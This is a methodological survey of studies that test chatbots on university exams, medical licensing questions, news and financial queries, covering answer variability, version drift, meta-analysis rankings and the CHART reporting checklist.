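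In mathematics it makes sense to mark the answer and the explanation separately, since a student can follow a clear explanation to a wrong result. In *Enough of the chit-chat*, Santandreu Calonge, Smail and Kamalov (2023) marked chatbots' answers to seven calculus and five statistics questions as right or wrong, and scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for clarity. GPT-4 did best. Bard was clearly weaker than both OpenAI models, and a small version of Meta's LLaMA did poorly.

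Twelve questions are too few to separate close rivals, and some of the paper's advice doesn't come from the test. For example, the paper recommends Bard for help with course registration and describes it as designed specifically for education, although Google had launched it as a general chatbot. More usefully, the paper cites an earlier test by Plevris and colleagues in which Bard beat ChatGPT on maths problems available online but did worse on original ones. A lecturer who sets textbook exercises could therefore get a different ranking from one who writes new questions.

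### Bloom's taxonomy

Several of these researchers expected chatbots to do well on simple questions and badly on those that require thought. To sort the questions, they used a classification that the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom published with colleagues in 1956. In its current wording it has six levels, which an English teacher could apply to *The Grapes of Wrath* like this:

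- Remember: name the author.
- Understand: explain why the Joad family leaves Oklahoma.
- Apply: use the idea of surplus labour to explain their wages in California.
- Analyse: show how the general chapters relate to the family's story.
- Evaluate: judge whether the ending works.
- Create: write a different last chapter.

Teachers usually call the last three levels "higher-order". Govender chose seven questions for each level and concluded that the chatbots struggled with the higher ones. His tables allow a check. These are the marks for all three chatbots together:

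| Level | Marks available | Marks awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Understand | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Apply | 36 | 31 | 86% |
| Analyse | 39 | 31 | 79% |
| Evaluate | 33 | 28 | 85% |
| Create | 54 | 35 | 65% |

The chatbots were very good at recall and weaker at creating, but their scores did not fall steadily in between, since they did better at evaluating than at understanding. The low score for "create" comes almost entirely from one six-mark question, on which Bing Chat got three marks and the other two got none. Without that question, the chatbots earned 32 of 36 marks at this level, or 89%, higher than at any other level except "remember".

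Govender also reports that 76% of the answers were incomplete, but this doesn't fit his average of 2.75 on a completeness scale from 1 to 3. His counts give an average of 1.25, or exactly 2.75 if the scale is reversed, so 76% of the answers were probably comprehensive.

In the ophthalmology study, both chatbots scored 87% on reasoning questions, about the same as on the other types. But there were only 15 reasoning questions, and ChatGPT gave poor answers to four of them.

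A much larger study did find that GPT-4's scores fell slightly as the Bloom level rose. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They asked each question in eight ways and took the most common answer. GPT-4 got 65.8% right and GPT-3.5 52.2%. GPT-4 also graded the open answers, slightly more generously than human markers did. The Bloom-level result comes from 207 of the questions, which two education researchers sorted by level. Most questions belonged to the first four levels, so the study provides little evidence about evaluating or creating.

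Difficulty, as rated by the lecturers, made more difference. GPT-4's accuracy on undergraduate questions was 38 percentage points lower for those rated "very hard" than for those rated "very easy". Students also tended to do worst on the more complex types of question, so harder exams are at best a partial defence against cheating.

Bloom's levels may predict so little partly because they describe what a student has to do to reach an answer, and a chatbot may get there another way. Rudolph and his co-authors regarded "critically discuss" as a sign of a higher-order question, but all four chatbots did relatively well on the advantages and disadvantages of outsourcing. Thousands of people have published their views on outsourcing, so a chatbot can repeat an evaluation without making one, as can a student who has read the right textbook.

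The Bloom labels are also uncertain. *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (2025) reports that some lecturers couldn't give the Bloom level of their own learning objectives when asked. Course level is no substitute, since all four of Williams' essay questions, from the first year to the master's course, began with "Describe".

### Exams and projects since 2024

Early chatbots often failed university engineering courses. *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports that ChatGPT scored 60.6% in one course, a D, and between 24% and 33% on three exams in another.

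In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) tested the free version of ChatGPT on a whole course in aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. To imitate a student who makes as little effort as possible, they pasted in each question and handed in the reply. Across 115 pieces of work, ChatGPT averaged 82.2% and the class 85.0%, both a B. The 82.2% was ChatGPT's best result from three ways of asking, and it involved also pasting in the relevant lecture notes and making several attempts at each question.

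ChatGPT's marks varied with the type of work:

| Type of work | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Exams | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 64.3% | 81.0% |

ChatGPT beat the class average on the exams, which required detailed written solutions as well as short answers. But the final exam largely reused homework and midterm problems with different numbers, so it partly tested whether a candidate could repeat a known method. The projects required students to write a working control program and justify its design in a report. ChatGPT's code mostly did the basic job but handled errors badly, and its reports contained advanced jargon and precise figures with nothing to support them.

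These results suggest that a task's length and openness matter more than its Bloom level. But they are two years old and come from a free product, so they are a poor guide to how the best models would do on such projects now.

Law exams test higher-order skills more directly. A typical exam describes an invented dispute, and the candidate must work out which rules apply and argue how a court should decide. Soon after ChatGPT's release, four professors at the University of Minnesota mixed its exam answers with those of real students and graded them blind. Reuters reported that ChatGPT scored below most of the students but just well enough to pass.

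Professors at the University of Maryland later tried newer models on their own final exams, grading them on the same curve as the students. GPT-4-turbo got grades from B+ down to D. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). The professors traced two of the lowest grades to causes other than poor reasoning. In administrative law, o3 didn't know that the Supreme Court had recently overruled a central case, and in another exam they had forgotten to give it a key part of the instructions. They also tried giving o3 a professor's full class notes for one exam, some 70,000 words, and it did slightly worse. (In Illinois, where the researchers selected only the relevant notes, ChatGPT did slightly better.)

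A year later GPT-5.5 got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. It had one fewer A+ than o3, but its worst grade was better. In TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), the professors suggest that progress may have stalled, though they concede that eight exams are a small sample. Grades on a curve also measure progress poorly near the top, because no answer can get more than an A+.

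In 2025, the professors knew which answers were o3's. For a blind test, they proposed telling the model to make occasional spelling mistakes, like a hurried student, and having the registrar paste its answers into the normal exam software. Until such a test confirms the grades, an A+ from Maryland is weaker evidence than the bare pass from Minnesota. Still, a model that earns mostly As on these exams can handle higher-order questions.

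### What the mark is worth to a learner

A lecturer sets an assignment to find out what a student can do. If ChatGPT gets a B by copying and pasting, a student's B on the same assignment no longer shows much about the student. ChatGPT's grade also depends on how the lecturer has designed the course. The averages that Puthumanaillam and colleagues report for Illinois fit a course in which homework counts for 20%, exams for 50% and projects for 30%:

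0.2 × 90.38 + 0.5 × 89.72 + 0.3 × 64.34 = 82.24

The same work would have earned ChatGPT 77% and the class 84% if exams had counted for 30% of the grade and projects for 50%. If exams had counted for 80% and there had been no projects, ChatGPT would have beaten the class by 90% to 86%.

The class average may also reflect students' use of AI. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a British survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI to prepare assessed work. If students in Illinois did something similar, their homework average of 91% includes some of ChatGPT's work, and the comparison understates the gap between ChatGPT and an unaided student, whichever scores higher.

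*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes grading only what the student adds. The lecturer first collects solutions that AI produces by itself. If a program has to be fast and use little memory, some of these solutions will be faster and others will need less memory. The best of them show which combinations of speed and memory use AI can already reach. A student who hands in one of those combinations gets a baseline grade and earns more only with a combination that none of the AI solutions match. This works where software can measure the result, but it would be hard to apply to an essay on cultural relativism.

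A high mark is more encouraging for someone who wants to learn, since it suggests that the chatbot can produce decent model answers. Chatbots may also be good at explaining. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that law professors preferred AI answers to students' questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time, and flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. The professors' opinions don't show whether students learn more from the AI answers, though.

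At least one of GPT-4's eight answers was right for 85.1% of the EPFL questions, but a beginner couldn't reliably tell which one. Khake and colleagues were considering students who check their own answers against a chatbot's. At the rate of poor answers they found, a student who revised 50 ophthalmology questions with GPT-3.5 would check about ten of her answers against poor ones, without knowing which ten.

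## Whether a chatbot gives the same answer when asked again

Borges and colleagues asked each of their EPFL questions in eight ways, but in most early comparisons, researchers asked each question only once. Because a model's word choice is partly random, they can't tell from a single answer how much luck was involved. They also can't detect version drift, a change over time in the answers of a product whose name stays the same.

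### One attempt or five

Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of answering a particular question correctly. A researcher who asks once will record either full marks or nothing, and 30% of the time she will conclude that the chatbot doesn't know the answer. If she asks five times in separate conversations, the possible results have these probabilities:

| Correct answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
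|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2% | 2.8% | 13.2% | 30.9% | 36.0% | 16.8% |

She will most likely see three or four correct answers and realise that the chatbot is often right but not dependable. Five attempts can still mislead her, though, because she has about a one in six chance of seeing five correct answers. Even a chatbot with only a 55% chance of being right each time would give five correct answers 5% of the time.

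Some researchers, including Borges and colleagues, ask a question several times and take the most common answer. This raises the score on questions the chatbot usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong. For example, if answers are marked simply right or wrong and each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five independent attempts will be right 84% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, the majority will be right 16% of the time.

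Some of the luck averages out over a whole exam. A chatbot with a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would usually score between 61 and 79. Another chatbot might get the same 30 questions wrong every time and always score exactly 70. A single sitting isn't enough to tell them apart. A student can check the first chatbot's answer by asking again, because a changed answer is a warning, but the second would repeat its mistakes.

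### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI gave software developers access to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions of each model the same questions, with randomness set almost to zero.

In one test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were told to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, reversing their ranking on this task.

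GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its working, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When it wasn't told to think step by step, its score fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in response to the paper's first version that part of the measured decline came from the choice of questions and from a change in formatting. That version tested only primes, while the revised paper uses equal numbers of primes and composites (numbers that aren't prime). In June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers in the revised test composite, so it was right on about 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two shares it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, total 98.7%.) GPT-4's score could therefore range from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending on the share of primes in the test.

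Formatting explains the apparent decline in programming. The researchers gave GPT-4 50 easy problems and counted an answer as correct only if the code ran exactly as delivered. The share of correct answers fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version added marks around the code that make it display neatly on a chat page but stop it from running. With the extra text removed, GPT-4 scored 52% in March and 70% in June. The added marks were a problem for a company whose software ran the code automatically, but a student copying code from the screen would have been better off in June.

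A chatbot's score can change little even when many of its answers change. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% when it was asked again, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was between right and wrong, about 8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

To check how much of the change was random, Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran some questions twice on the same version. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5's answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time in the March version and 7.0% in the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of its answers changed, far more than chance would produce. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June, so a study that counted refusals as wrong would have recorded a large drop in accuracy.

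*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month. Its score on a reading comprehension test dropped from 58% in March to 48% in April. Its results changed mainly between March and April and between June and July, and were stable from April to June. This suggests that ChatGPT's performance changes in steps, when OpenAI releases an update, rather than declining gradually.

Drift remains a problem for newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Developers can avoid some drift by choosing a dated version, as long as the company still offers it.

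### Audits of public information and news

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. After ten weeks of testing, its staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the user rewords the question.

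Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. They more often presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

Asking a question once a day can't separate drift from chance. A chatbot with a constant 70% chance of being right would switch between right and wrong from one day to the next 42% of the time, even without an update. A researcher would need several attempts each day to tell the difference. Search results also change from day to day.

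A chatbot can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by repeating outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one tester that Francis was pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of four chatbots. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked them the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant issue in 45%. Gemini's rate was 76%, twice as high as any other chatbot's.

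Gemini's result is due to poor sourcing. Journalists found significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, often because it gave no usable link or the linked page didn't support the claim. All four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. The broadcasters had asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which most users wouldn't do, and the journalists who rated the answers worked for the organisations the chatbots were citing.

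NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a different test that August. It measured how often chatbots repeated false claims, and The Decoder reported the results by chatbot:

| Chatbot | Any significant issue, EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Repeated false claims, NewsGuard, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 47% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 40% |
| Copilot | 37% | 37% |
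| Gemini | 76% | 17% |

The order is exactly reversed. The two tests were less than three months apart, so the likeliest reason is that they measured different things. A chatbot can reject a false claim without linking to a proper source. (NewsGuard's percentages fit 30 answers per chatbot, too few to separate ChatGPT from Copilot.)

In August 2024, Perplexity rejected every false claim in NewsGuard's test, but within a year it was repeating nearly half of them. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. In 2025, NewsGuard found false claims in 35% of answers. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots did better in a later test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR, mostly debunking falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The different choice of claims may explain part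 of the improvement.

Among the chatbot answers the BBC itself collected, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and changed some of the questions, so the results don't show how much any one product changed.

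DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, which describe Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model Google has since replaced.

### Why 57% of financial answers were "wrong"

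In September 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, a British company, sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are a poor substitute for them. It tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, and asked each model every question five times. The 57% is an average over 17 models, because Saturn left out one that its maker had retired.

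An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. This is a strict standard. If a question has six required points and a chatbot includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass only 53% of the time.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that incompleteness, such as missing figures, limits or deadlines, accounted for 55.5% of failures, or about 32% of all answers. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or between 3% and 4% of all answers. "Wrong or incomplete" would therefore describe the failures more fairly than "wrong".

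Some of the mistakes were still serious. One answer about pension tax could have cost a saver £17,500, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. Chatbots also advised people in debt to pay off their highest-interest loans first, even though falling behind on rent or council tax could have led to eviction or a visit from bailiffs.

Claude Opus 5 did best, failing 39% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 82%. Both are Anthropic models, so a ranking that listed only "Claude" would not show this difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 73% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Luna 58%. But Gemini came first with 68%, and ChatGPT got 60%, when Which?, a British consumer organisation, scored answers to 15 money questions on five qualities. The versions, questions and scoring rules all differed, and any of these could have changed the order.

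Averaging five attempts at each of Saturn's 121 questions reduces the effect of luck, but the 605 answers aren't fully independent of one another. For Claude Opus 5, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way if all 605 answers were treated as independent, and about 9 if only the 121 questions were counted. The true margin is somewhere in between. The averages also don't show whether Claude fails the same questions every time or answers a question well on one attempt and badly on the next, which is what a saver would most like to know.

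### How long a ranking lasts, and what repetition costs

A ranking describes the versions tested, and it can go out of date as soon as a company replaces one of them. A ranking of close rivals probably holds for only a few months. GPT-3.5 overtook GPT-4 on prime numbers within three months, and OpenAI moved from the GPT-5.6 models in Saturn's test to the GPT-6 series before the end of the year. Journals often take longer than a few months to publish a paper, as happened with Tiller and colleagues' medical audit.

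Findings about the kinds of mistakes chatbots make seem to stay true for longer. In 2025, the broadcasters found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and Full Fact found the same problem in newer models in 2026.

Repeating questions adds little work if software can mark the answers. Asking three chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions once produces 300 answers, while asking five times on each of two dates produces 3,000. A program can check either set against an answer key in moments. If the answers were written and a specialist needed five minutes to mark each one, the first set would take 25 hours and the second 250. A second rater would double the total hours.

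A quicker option is to ask 80 of the questions once and the other 20 five times each, then ask those 20 another five times each a few months later. That takes 840 answers, or 70 hours of marking. The repeated attempts on each date would show how much the answers vary by chance, and any larger change between the dates would be a sign of drift. Researchers who only want a more precise average for one date would gain more by using the extra hours for new questions, because 500 questions asked once give a narrower margin of error than 100 asked five times.

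## What reviews of the whole literature found

A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of existing studies. Chatbot studies are hard to pool because no study has tested every chatbot, and 70% on an easy exam is a worse result than 70% on a hard one. A network meta-analysis addresses both problems by comparing chatbots only within the same study, then linking the studies through the chatbots they share.

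### Ranking chatbots that nobody tested together

Suppose one study gives ChatGPT and Bard 100 hard questions, and ChatGPT answers 60 correctly and Bard 40. Another study gives Bard and Ernie Bot 100 easy questions, and Bard answers 80 correctly and Ernie Bot 75. Ernie Bot's percentage is higher than ChatGPT's, but its questions were easier.

The usual method works with odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. On the hard exam ChatGPT's odds were 60/40, or 1.5, and Bard's were 40/60, or 0.67, so ChatGPT's were 2.25 times as high. On the easy exam Bard's odds (80/20) were 1.33 times Ernie's (75/25). Multiplying the two ratios gives the missing comparison:

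2.25 × 1.33 = 3

ChatGPT's odds should therefore be about three times Ernie's on the same exam. On the easy exam, that would mean 90% for ChatGPT and 75% for Ernie.

This estimate is less certain than either of the comparisons behind it because it combines the chance error in both. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 7.2. The multiplication also assumes that Bard was the same in both studies and that the gaps between chatbots don't depend on the questions. Both assumptions are doubtful, because Google replaced the model behind Bard twice in 2023, and Ernie 3.5's rank against two OpenAI models that year ranged from first to third depending on the question set. Researchers could check the indirect estimate against a third study if one tests ChatGPT and Ernie together.

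Once every pair has an estimate, the software draws thousands of plausible sets of results and ranks the chatbots in each. The usual summary is SUCRA, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve". With *n* options, it follows from a chatbot's average rank:

SUCRA = (*n* − average rank) / (*n* − 1)

If ChatGPT comes first of three in 80% of the draws and second in the other 20%, its average rank is 1.2 and its SUCRA is 0.9. A SUCRA of 0.9 doesn't mean ChatGPT answers 90% of questions correctly, and it could score just as high if all three chatbots were terrible. SUCRA also doesn't measure the size of a lead. With enough data, a chatbot that is one percentage point better than its rivals will come first in almost every draw.

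### The largest ranking and its odd results

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, pooled 168 medical studies found by October 2024, with 35,896 questions and 3,063 patient cases. They excluded studies that didn't specify the model version, used images or reached the models through an API. Most of the questions (33,838, from 105 studies) were "objective", meaning exam questions with a fixed answer. GPT-4o ranked first on these. The network had 30 options, one of which was "people", so the formula can turn each SUCRA back into an average rank:

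| Option | SUCRA, objective questions | Average rank out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3 | 0.77 | 7.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.74 | 8.6 |
| People | 0.62 | 12.1 |
| Bard | 0.44 | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.24 | 22.9 |

Some of these rankings are hard to believe. GPT-3 dates from 2020, yet it ranks slightly above Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of 2024, and far above its successor, GPT-3.5. The most likely cause is that very few studies compared GPT-3 with other models. If only one study included it, and it happened to score nearly as well as GPT-4 on that study's 50 questions, it would rank close to GPT-4, whose high position rests on dozens of other studies that never tested GPT-3. A wrong label could have the same effect, since some early writers called ChatGPT a GPT-3 chatbot. Aeyeconsult, a chatbot built on GPT-4 to answer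 questions about eye disease, ranked second for medical questions in general, presumably also because of a few favourable comparisons.

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks about six places below Bard, its much older predecessor. Differences in the question sets or in how studies scored refusals could explain this, since both Google models often refused to answer in some studies. Wang and colleagues accept that the newer models in their review don't always beat older ones, and suggest that having few studies of the newer models may have biased the results.

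They also ranked the models by medical field, and Bard came first in orthopaedics. Their introduction describes two studies that disagree about Bard. In one, Bard answered all 120 orthopaedic exam questions correctly, clearly beating both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the other, Bard scored 76% and GPT-4 scored 83% on questions from a textbook of weight-loss surgery. The studies used different questions, so both sets of scores could be right, but they also ranked Bard and GPT-4 in opposite orders.

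A perfect score can have a very large effect in a network meta-analysis because its odds are infinite. One common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one, which turns Bard's 120 out of 120 into odds of 241. A rival with 96 right answers out of 120 (80%) would have odds of about 4, so Bard's odds in this one study would be about 60 times the rival's. Yet Bard's SUCRA in orthopaedics was only 0.72, just ahead of people at 0.68, so its first place was far from certain.

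The direct and indirect evidence on objective questions disagreed for three pairs, two of which compared people with a chatbot (Bing Chat in one, Perplexity in the other). Disagreement in those two is unsurprising, because "people" can mean students in one study and specialists in another. No other pair showed a significant conflict, but a check based on one or two small studies would detect only the largest conflicts.

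GPT-4 ranked first for open-ended questions, with a SUCRA of 0.87, but none of the 34 studies (2,026 questions) behind that ranking included a result for GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. The network had no evidence that GPT-4 was better than GPT-4o at either open-ended or multiple-choice questions, though a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that doctors should use GPT-4 for open-ended questions and GPT-4o for multiple-choice ones. For naming the single most likely diagnosis, people ranked first, followed by two older symptom checkers, Ada Health and WebMD, and then GPT-4.

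### Pooled scores on medical licensing exams

Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, covered only licensing exams, but they report accuracy as well as rank. They found 41 studies up to June 2025, containing 120 separate evaluations of a model on an exam. Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, pooled 36 studies up to that February. The number of evaluations behind each figure is in brackets:

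| Model | Kasagga and colleagues | Nouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.4% (2) | not included |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% (2) | not included |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% (12) | not included |
| Bing Chat | 84.5% (3) | 79% (4) |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% (45) | 81% (30) |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% (32) | 60% (23) |

The gap of more than 20 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is the best-supported result in either review, because researchers tested both models on many exams, often in the same study. However, the two reviews share at least six studies, so they are not independent evidence for it.

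The score for o1 is much less secure. Its two evaluations used 325 and 323 questions, both from the American exam. The confidence interval, 93.8% to 97.0%, is what the ordinary formula gives for a single exam of 648 questions. It therefore accounts only for chance in which American questions the researchers used, not for how o1 would do in Chinese or Japanese. Kasagga and colleagues found that models scored 7 to 8 points lower on the Chinese and Japanese exams than on the American one, and about 7 points higher on the German one.

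One of DeepSeek-R1's two evaluations used the Chinese exam, which put it at a disadvantage. After adjusting for the exam, the researchers estimated that DeepSeek-R1 was 12.7 points more accurate than GPT-4 and that o1 was 12.1 points more accurate. The adjustment moved DeepSeek-R1 ahead of o1, but the 0.6-point difference between them is far too small to matter. OpenAI has also replaced o1 several times since.

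Bard's results show why a network meta-analysis can be better than a simple average. Bard's pooled accuracy was above 60%, higher than GPT-3.5's 56.3%, but its estimate in the network meta-analysis was about a point below GPT-3.5's. Studies tested Bard on only a few exams, including one in Peru on which most models did well, while GPT-3.5 was also tested on many of the harder Chinese and Japanese ones. On the same exams, the two did about equally well.

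But combining studies in a network doesn't correct faults in the studies themselves. Six evaluations covered Bard, and four of them appear to come from Chen and colleagues, who left unanswered questions out of their percentages. Another came from Antwerp, where only Bard got extra attempts.

The two reviews also report overall accuracies of about 74% and 72%. These figures average GPT-3.5 with much stronger models, so they don't describe any one chatbot. Kasagga and colleagues call their figure robust because removing any one study hardly changed it, but that is usually true of an average of 120 results. I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance, is more informative, and it was about 99% in both reviews. In Kasagga and colleagues' review, it was still 88% after allowing for the model and the exam, so something else about the studies was affecting the scores.

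Nouri and colleagues checked one possible cause, contamination, which occurs when models have already seen the questions. Models averaged 73% on questions from public databases and 71% on institutions' internal exams, which suggests that contamination made little difference. The comparison is rough because the two groups of studies also used different models and questions of different difficulty.

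### ChatGPT against Bard

*Comparative analysis of ChatGPT and Gemini (Bard) in medical inquiry* (Fattah, Salih and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 studies from 2023 that compared the two chatbots on a total of 1,177 medical questions. ChatGPT averaged 72.1% and Bard 63.4%. The review calls Bard "Gemini", although all the tests predate the Gemini models.

ChatGPT's average of 72% combines different measures. For some studies, Fattah and colleagues used the share of correct answers, while for others they converted a rating into a percentage, so that 3.15 points out of 5 became an accuracy of 63%. The average also combines two versions of ChatGPT, so it describes neither accurately. Their table makes it possible to separate the versions, and both scored higher than Bard. GPT-4 averaged 81% against Bard's 71% in five studies, and GPT-3.5 averaged 58% against 52% in six.

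The confidence interval for ChatGPT's lead, 7.8 to 9.6 points, is much too narrow. It matches a calculation that treats all 1,177 questions as independent measurements of the lead, even though most of the studies reported only one average for each chatbot. With the same spread and 11 independent studies, the margin would be about nine points either way instead of about one, and the interval would just include zero.

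### What the studies leave out

Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, examined 137 studies of chatbots' health advice found by October 2023. They recorded the studies' methods rather than the chatbots' scores. ChatGPT appeared in 135 of the studies, Bard in 11 and Bing Chat in 8.

Only one study fully described the model version. That is a strict test, and a footnote adds that 59 of the ChatGPT studies did distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. The other 76 did not, although the two models' scores differ by 26 points in the licensing exam review.

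In 89 studies (65.0%, misstated as 64.5% in the abstract of Huo and colleagues' review), the researchers judged the answers by their own opinion, without citing a source. Only 21 used clinical guidelines. Sixteen reported blinding, three reported repeating questions to check consistency, and none reported putting the answers in random order for the raters. Some teams may have taken these precautions without mentioning them.

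Kasagga and colleagues thought much better of the 41 studies in their review. They rated all of them as having a low risk of bias, both in how they used and prompted the models and in whether they tested the models under similar conditions. These ratings are too generous, even though the two reviews looked at different kinds of study and an exam with an answer key leaves less room for bias than a doctor's opinion of a written answer. The 41 include the Antwerp study, which gave Bard extra attempts, and the paper by Chen and colleagues, who probably tested GPT-4o a year after the other models. Kasagga and colleagues marked down one study for translating its questions from Persian, but not the Antwerp study, which had used machine translation. They also list differences in prompting as a possible reason for the variation they couldn't explain, which is hard to reconcile with rating every study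 as low-risk on prompting.

Wang and colleagues rated none of their 168 studies as high-risk, using a scale designed for studies of patients. Huo and colleagues declined to rate quality because no validated tool existed for chatbot studies. That seems more defensible, though it leaves readers without a way to tell good studies from bad ones.

### The CHART checklist

The audit became the starting point for CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. To draw it up, the CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, surveyed 531 people, including doctors, statisticians, journal editors and patients. A panel of 48 then settled the wording over three four-hour meetings. According to the EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting guidelines for health research, six journals published the result simultaneously. It has 12 items, divided into 39 parts, and many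 of them correspond to gaps in the older studies:

| Detail | Reported in the 137 older studies | What CHART asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 fully described the version | Name, version and date of release or last update |
| Date of the test | 54 | Day, month and year, with city and country |
| Prompts | 93 in full | All of them, and how the researchers developed them |
| Answers | 65 in full | All of them |
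| Blinding | 16 | Whether raters knew which chatbot they were judging |
| Repeated questions | 3 | Any check on whether answers can be reproduced |

The CHART Collaborative stresses that its checklist is a guide to reporting, not a test of quality. A researcher who writes "the raters were not blinded" has met the requirement on blinding. One of the 2026 studies that used the checklist, *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, likewise states that completing it did not validate the study's methods.

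Two other studies from 2026 show how much the reporting has improved. In April, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 53 questions about survival and recurrence for *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*. Five blinded raters judged 91% of Gemini's answers safe, 79% of ChatGPT's and 62% of DeepSeek's. Only the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant. Gemini also had the highest accuracy scores, and the answers from Microsoft's Copilot were the easiest to read.

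A month later, in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked the same five chatbots 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. This time ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek were more accurate than the other two, and Gemini was the easiest to read. No two chatbots differed significantly in safety.

Besides the change of topic, several differences between these papers could explain the contradiction, whereas with studies from 2023 a reader could have done little more than note it. Jiang and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro and an older DeepSeek model, while Zhou and colleagues list Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with web search switched on for DeepSeek. The reader can't tell which of these differences mattered, but another researcher could change them one at a time.

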